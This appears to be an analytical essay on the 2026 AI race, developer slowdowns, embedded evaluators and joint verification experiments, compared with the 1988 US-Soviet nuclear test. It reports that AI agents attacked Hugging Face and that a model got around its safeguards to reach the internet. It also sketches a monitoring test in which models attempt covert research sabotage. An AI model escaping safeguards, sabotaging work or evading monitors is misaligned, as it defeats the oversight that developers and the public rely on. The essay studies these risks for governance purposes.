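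A laboratory experiment suggests that people who know the risk may respond more to a rival than to the risk itself. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired several hundred participants in a game with repeated choices between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 but increased the player's own chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no clear difference, contrary to the preregistered hypothesis. In an unplanned analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high after the opponent had made one, and players who fell behind took more risks. The players could harm only themselves and were not running companies, so this is weak evidence about developers. But if developers behave in the same way,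 a release that shows a rival it is behind could make that rival less careful.

### What 2026 adds

The events of 2026 are the closest thing to a test of whether developers learn enough from a race to agree to slow down. Two of them already favored slowing down together in January. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answering "I think so" when an interviewer asked if he would support a pause that every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

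In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve AI models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he cited the attack and AI's growing role in building its successors. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits, and that governments eventually seek agreement with authoritarian states. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman said OpenAI would also let in independent evaluators. OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models that month, after one got around its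 safeguards and reached the internet.

The companies had learned something about a technology they share. Anthropic did not have to suffer the attack on Hugging Face to draw conclusions about its own agents, just as a developer in Choi and colleagues' model can learn from a rival's failure. But this may not have required racing, since the evidence came from an internal evaluation that a developer with no rivals might also have run. Amodei and Hassabis already wanted a joint pause in January, so the attack probably did more to make them act than to change what they wanted.

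Governments saw the same public evidence but did not move closer to agreement. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Both objections are about who would end up ahead, so more evidence of danger might not answer either. The dispute looks more like a commitment problem than a disagreement that another incident could settle.

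Even the companies did not all mean the same thing by slowing down. Outlook India reports that Elon Musk, who endorsed the call, thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That could reduce misuse, but rivals would keep competing without their most reliable evidence of each other's strength.

Anthropic went further on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model until at least January. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) puts the pretraining delay at six weeks or more and says smaller research projects continue. Amodei said no incident had prompted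 the delay.

A rival would have trouble telling why Anthropic delayed. In Moscarini and Squintani's model, a firm that quits reveals its pessimism about the project, but Anthropic might have seen something worrying in its unreleased models, or it might feel far enough ahead to pause. The delay also looks cheap. At the 40% growth rate in the earlier example, a six-week delay would cost a firm about 5% of its profits, and Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed. A rival that doubted whether Anthropic would ever stop for long has little reason to change its mind.

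The 14-day wait is small too. If a company trained a frontier model every four months, the wait would lengthen each cycle by at most about 12%. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the same report, says Amodei wants the law to impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which could lengthen the cycle by 50% to 75%. A legal requirement would also bind Anthropic's rivals, so Anthropic would not have to stop first.

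On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence and raising the limit as safety methods improve. OpenAI wants to track progress with perplexity (*e* raised to the power of a model's loss), but its chief scientist concedes that laboratories calculate it differently. Suppose two models give the same probability to a page of text, but one divides the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,500. If the first has a perplexity of 10, the second has a perplexity of 4.6 and looks much better. Unlike armies, which can agree on who holds a fort, developers that want to limit capability would first have to agree on how to measure it.

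Laboratories that agree to slow down might also break the law, because an agreement between competitors could look like a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such a slowdown would be legal. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down at all. Some observers think a slower race would benefit the laboratories financially, since each new model costs more than the last. If so, their support for a slowdown is weaker evidence of how dangerous they think AI is.

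By early December the companies had agreed to more oversight but had not set a common pace. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX met White House officials on 3 December to discuss an accord they had signed earlier. They agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. If the auditors can see what a company is training and may tell its rivals, they could shorten the delay that keeps Fudenberg and Koh's firms racing, but none of the deadlines CNA lists limits training. Anthropic says it will extend its own delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. OpenAI would then have to decide whether to wait as well.

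## Running the decisive experiments jointly

Anthropic and OpenAI could run a test together even if they disagreed about how long to wait. In a joint experiment, rivals design, watch and learn from a test together, so neither has to take the other's word for the result. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with nuclear explosions in 1988.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

Two treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, from 1974 and 1976, limited underground nuclear explosions to 150 kilotons. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), both countries had observed the treaties since 1977 without ratifying them. But the Reagan administration suspected that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit, and the two governments disagreed about how to check.

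Analysts estimated the size of a foreign test from the seismic waves that reached other countries. *Test ban compliance*, an article in Science, calls these estimates too inaccurate to judge compliance. One difficulty was that hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the waves than the colder rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so equal explosions produce different readings at distant stations. Suppose magnitude rises by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, and an explosion in Kazakhstan registers 0.3 higher than an equal one in Nevada. An analyst using the Nevada formula would then take a 100-kiloton Soviet test for one of about 250 kilotons.

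The United States preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole near the bomb, and the shock wave spreading through the rock crushes the cable. Instruments record how quickly the cable shortens, which indicates the yield. American officials said this method was accurate to within about 30%, whereas an estimate from distant seismographs could be wrong by a factor of two. So a test at the 150-kiloton limit might register as anything from 115 to 195 kilotons with CORRTEX, and from 75 to 300 with distant seismographs. But CORRTEX required foreign technicians at the test site, and the Soviet Union wanted to use seismic measurements.

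Specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Under the compromise described in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*, the two sides would try either method on explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at each other's sites, and any method that proved accurate would become part of the checks for both treaties.

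They exploded one bomb in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another in Kazakhstan on 14 September, and both sides measured both explosions. On the day of the second explosion, the White House claimed that the tests had demonstrated CORRTEX's effectiveness and should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). Given the timing, this claim probably owed little to a careful analysis of the data. The following year, the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Göran Ekström used seismic records to estimate the Soviet explosion at about 113 kilotons, close to the on-site measurements. This supported the Soviet view that seismology could work, at least once analysts had allowed for the local rock.

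The treaty protocol the two presidents signed in June 1990 used both methods. For any test planned to exceed 50 kilotons, the other side could measure the explosion on site and record it at seismic stations inside the testing country. The treaties came into force that December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test in October, so no American team ever measured a Soviet explosion under the new rules.

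Van der Vink and Paine credit the whole renegotiation, from 1982 to 1990, with changing attitudes towards Soviet compliance. It is harder to say how much the two explosions contributed, because relations had already improved under Mikhail Gorbachev, and better relations may have made both the experiment and the protocol possible. But the experiment gave the negotiators measurements that both sides had helped to make. It tested their instruments and revealed very little about their bombs, which probably made it easier to accept.

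### When a developer would join

Neither superpower could have tested its instruments at the other's site without permission. AI developers, however, can often find things out alone, so they need a reason to share the work. Suppose two developers, A and B, can learn some fact either alone, at a cost of 10 each, or together, at a cost of 5 each. If they work alone, the first to learn it gains 8 and the other loses 8.

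If A has an 80% chance of being first, it can expect to gain 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 8 = 4.8 from racing. That is less than the 5 it saves by joining, so it joins. If its chance is 90%, it can expect to gain 6.4 from racing, so it refuses to join.

| A's chance of being first | A's expected gain from racing | Most that A would pay towards a joint cost of 10 | Does A join if they split the cost equally? |
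|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| 80% | 4.8 | 5.2 | Yes |
| 90% | 6.4 | 3.6 | No |
| 100% | 8 | 2 | No |

B can still persuade A to join by paying more than half. When A's chance is 90%, B expects to lose 6.4 in a race on top of the 10 it would spend, so it should be willing to pay 7 while A pays 3. But if each developer thinks it has a 90% chance of being first, neither will pay more than 3.6. Together they would cover only 7.2 of the 10, so no split would satisfy both.

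A developer's willingness to join also depends on the question. If being first is worth less than 5, even a developer that is certain to win will join. The first developer to discover that its monitoring misses sabotage probably gains little over its rivals, whereas the first to discover a better training method could gain a lot.

The saving from joining may also be smaller than it looks. If A is going to train the model for its customers anyway, joining might save it only 1, and it would refuse to join if its chance of being first exceeded 56%. A might also join and secretly run the test beforehand. In the example, that would cost 10 and gain at most 8, but it would be worthwhile if A had already planned the training run for other reasons. Joint experiments are therefore most promising for tests that nobody would run for profit.

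### Designing a joint AI experiment

Suppose two developers want to know whether monitoring keeps working as AI agents become more capable. They could tell a series of models to sabotage a piece of research without attracting attention, and count how many attempts the monitoring system misses.

This question suits a joint experiment because neither developer knows the answer and both need it. In other cases, rivals may choose a question so harmless that the answer would change nothing. To guard against this, each side can write down what it expects to find and what it would do after each possible result. If no result would change what either side does, the experiment is mostly for show.

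The scale is harder to choose. The 1988 explosions were close to the legal limit, so nobody could object that the methods had worked only on small bombs. A joint test on a model larger than any yet built would be equally convincing, but the developers would have to build the model they were worried about. They could instead train three models with 1%, 3% and 10% of the computing power of the largest run so far. Together these would use 14% of that run's computing power and cover a tenfold range. By the earlier rule of thumb, this supports a forecast for a model the size of the largest run, but not for one ten times larger. Agreeing on this scale means accepting an alarming result from these models as readily as a reassuring one, rather than dismissing it because the models are small.

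If one developer hosts the whole experiment, it could supply a tamer model than the one it uses, or copy its rival's test questions and train on them. Running the same test on both developers' computers makes this harder. The developers can also record a cryptographic hash of each model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Matching hashes prove that both sites tested the same file, but not that the host uses that file for its own research. If the two sites get clearly different results from the same model, someone may have interfered. The software around the model could also be responsible, as it was for much of the difference in GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, so the developers should check the software first.

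The raw records of what the agents did are the best evidence, but they may also reveal how a developer trains and uses its models. The host's rival has to trust a summary if only the host reads them, but the host has a reason to leave out its most interesting models if everybody can. A small joint team could read everything and pass on only figures agreed in advance, such as the number of missed attempts for each model. It should also report any records it could not see. Someone outside the company has to read the passages the host removed to check whether they are mostly unfavourable results. If they are, the host is probably protecting its reputation as well as its methods.

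The developers also need to agree in advance how each will respond to the result. For example, they could make 300 sabotage attempts and agree that both will stop using unsupervised agents for research if the monitor misses more than eight, and won't resume until they have a better monitor. A monitor that misses 1% of attempts would miss about three, and one that misses 5% would miss about 15. For either monitor, the count would fall on the wrong side of the threshold less than 4% of the time. A developer that won't say beforehand which result would change its behaviour will probably find a flaw in any result it dislikes. Even a sincere promise may fail if the result puts one developer far ahead, so the rule should require the same visible action from both.

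Finally, a rival may gain the ability being measured from the test. The CORRTEX cable lay in the rock outside the bomb, and the 1990 protocol allowed devices to stop it from picking up signals that might reveal the bomb's design. A visiting AI team could similarly submit tasks and receive counts without seeing the weights, code or training data. But even a count can reveal something useful. Soviet physicists learned from the Mike test that a much better bomb was possible, and a rival could learn where to look from a joint test of a secret training method. In the sabotage test, the joint team should protect the list of missed attempts, because it would be a guide to evading the monitor. Visitors who ask for details they don't need for the measurement may be trying to learn the method. It is also suspicious if their own models soon show the same unusual improvement, though they may have found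 the method independently.

### Tests by government institutes and rival laboratories

National AI institutes have already run joint tests, but mostly among countries on friendly terms. The British AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network founded in 2024 with ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. China is not a member. The network ran exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, and later a third on AI agents. The United States is not among the third exercise's participants listed in the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*.

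In the third exercise, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The aim was to improve the methods for testing agents, much as the 1988 experiment tested ways of measuring explosions. By July 2026 the network had completed its first guide to good practice. This work is useful because governments that later want to compare dangerous models will need methods they all trust. But the members did not have to reveal a secret model to a rival or agree to act on what they found.

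In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which reduced their errors but made them less useful. The companies learned little about unreleased models, and neither had promised to change anything as a result.

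METR went further in early 2026, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR says the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it notes in the report. The four rivals did not design the exercise together or see each other's raw results, but they let the same outsider study models they were hiding from each other. A joint experiment could begin with the same arrangement.

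### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. This reasoning applies to sharing evidence with rivals as well as with the public.

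Anthropic began giving METR this access in October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval before publishing. OpenAI announced pilots with four groups on 16 November. The pilots' terms appear in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the documents quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

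| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access much like an employee's, except to customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | No prior approval. Anthropic can remove narrow kinds of information, and METR can say whether it thinks the removals were justified |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved models and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | After OpenAI removes confidential information |
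| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with limits on which staff they can talk to | Two reports. Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally | Nothing about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings |
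| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings as work proceeds, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September, as Transluce acknowledges. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the evaluators' staff and chooses which employees they can interview. Evaluators can, however, ask to speak to other employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, points out that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

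The pilots are still more than OpenAI was required to offer, and Mowshowitz is right to welcome them while holding the company to its earlier promise. Apollo and Transluce can also explain publicly how OpenAI's limits affected their conclusions, so readers can at least tell where evidence is missing. Transluce will list the access requests that OpenAI refused.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most to a rival. Transluce may discover what Anthropic would need to know before agreeing to slow down, but it can tell only OpenAI and the board committee. Anthropic's terms with METR are better in this respect, because METR can publish its own assessments of risks and incidents.

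Companies may also try to stop evaluators from working for competitors. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that companies fear evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion in October would bar evaluators from working inside two laboratories at the same time. That would reduce leaks, but a joint experiment needs someone who can give both laboratories' models the same test. A longer gap between assignments would not solve this, because the models would have changed by then. The companies could instead let the same small team work at both laboratories and strictly limit what it can take away, as the sabotage experiment would require.

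In September, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks each company to admit several organisations and let them say where they disagree. That would make it harder for one friendly evaluator to give a misleading picture. But evaluators cannot make a company act, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that their work may achieve little if the findings don't influence decisions about development. The evaluators' agreements mostly cover access and publication, so the companies would still have to agree on what to do about a bad result.

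### The dialogue between the United States and China

In September the US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, but they have not announced a joint test. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official accounts of the agreement, which are almost identical except that the Americans call the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese call it AI.

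On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said they wanted a person involved in any major military action that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that the details of the incident channel still had to be settled. The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

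The politics are less promising. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes Trump telling the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". In the same week, his administration further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Bessent argued that competition did not affect the military agreement, but a government that wants to keep its lead may see a joint test of frontier models as a threat to that lead.

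Exchanging testing methods would be a sensible first step, as the meetings of weapons specialists were in 1987. Both governments could test the same open-weight model on their own computers and compare the results. Chinese companies publish many such models, so neither side would have to reveal a secret one. If the results differed, the specialists could find out why before anyone relied on the tests to check an agreement. Both governments would learn whether they could trust each other's measurements, though not who had the stronger unreleased model.

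### A shared international laboratory

Some researchers would like governments to build a permanent laboratory together. In 2023 Lewis Ho and colleagues examined several possible international bodies, including a safety project modelled partly on CERN, the European physics laboratory. The project would give researchers from many countries computing power and access to advanced models. In the same year, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a much more ambitious multinational consortium, which would develop the most advanced AI while its member governments prohibited such work everywhere else.

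The more ambitious plan would remove the race, because no developer could get ahead by working alone. But the members would have to make sure nobody was training a large model in secret, and if they could do that reliably, they could also enforce a limit on everyone without building a laboratory. Supporters can reply that a shared laboratory would also give countries the technology's benefits, so they may be more willing to accept inspections than they would be under a limit alone. That is plausible for countries far behind. In the earlier example, though, a developer sure of being first would pay at most 2 of the joint cost of 10, so the leading country would probably want others to pay most of the cost or give up something else in return.

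The United States proposed a similar bargain in 1946, the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto over punishments. It also objected that the Americans would keep their bombs until the controls were in place, while everybody else gave up the chance to build one. An AI leader that kept its best models while a shared laboratory took shape would face the same objection.

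A shared laboratory might also move too slowly. The partners in ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, signed their agreement in 2006 and hoped to start the reactor about ten years later. The current plan is to begin research in 2034. Delay would do little harm if nobody outside the laboratory could get ahead, and some supporters would welcome it. But if outside companies kept working at their current pace, the laboratory would be studying obsolete models within a year.

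Researchers at a shared AI laboratory could take valuable methods home to a national programme, whereas a physicist visiting CERN has little to steal because CERN publishes its results and does no military work. Giving the methods to every member would make leaks between members matter less, but a single spy could still pass the methods to a country or company that had accepted none of the limits. A laboratory with no competitors would also give a great deal of power to whoever controlled it. Member governments could share that control, but they might then have trouble agreeing on what to do in an emergency.

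A laboratory that only tests models avoids some of these difficulties. It would need permanent staff, secure computers and methods its members agree on, but not the ability to train the world's best model. Ho and colleagues worried that companies might refuse to give an outside project access to their models, and that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they could do more good. Having evaluators work inside the companies, as METR now does at Anthropic, partly addresses both concerns, because the model stays on its developer's computers and the researchers work beside the people who built it. Governments could start by paying one such team to run the same test at two rival companies.
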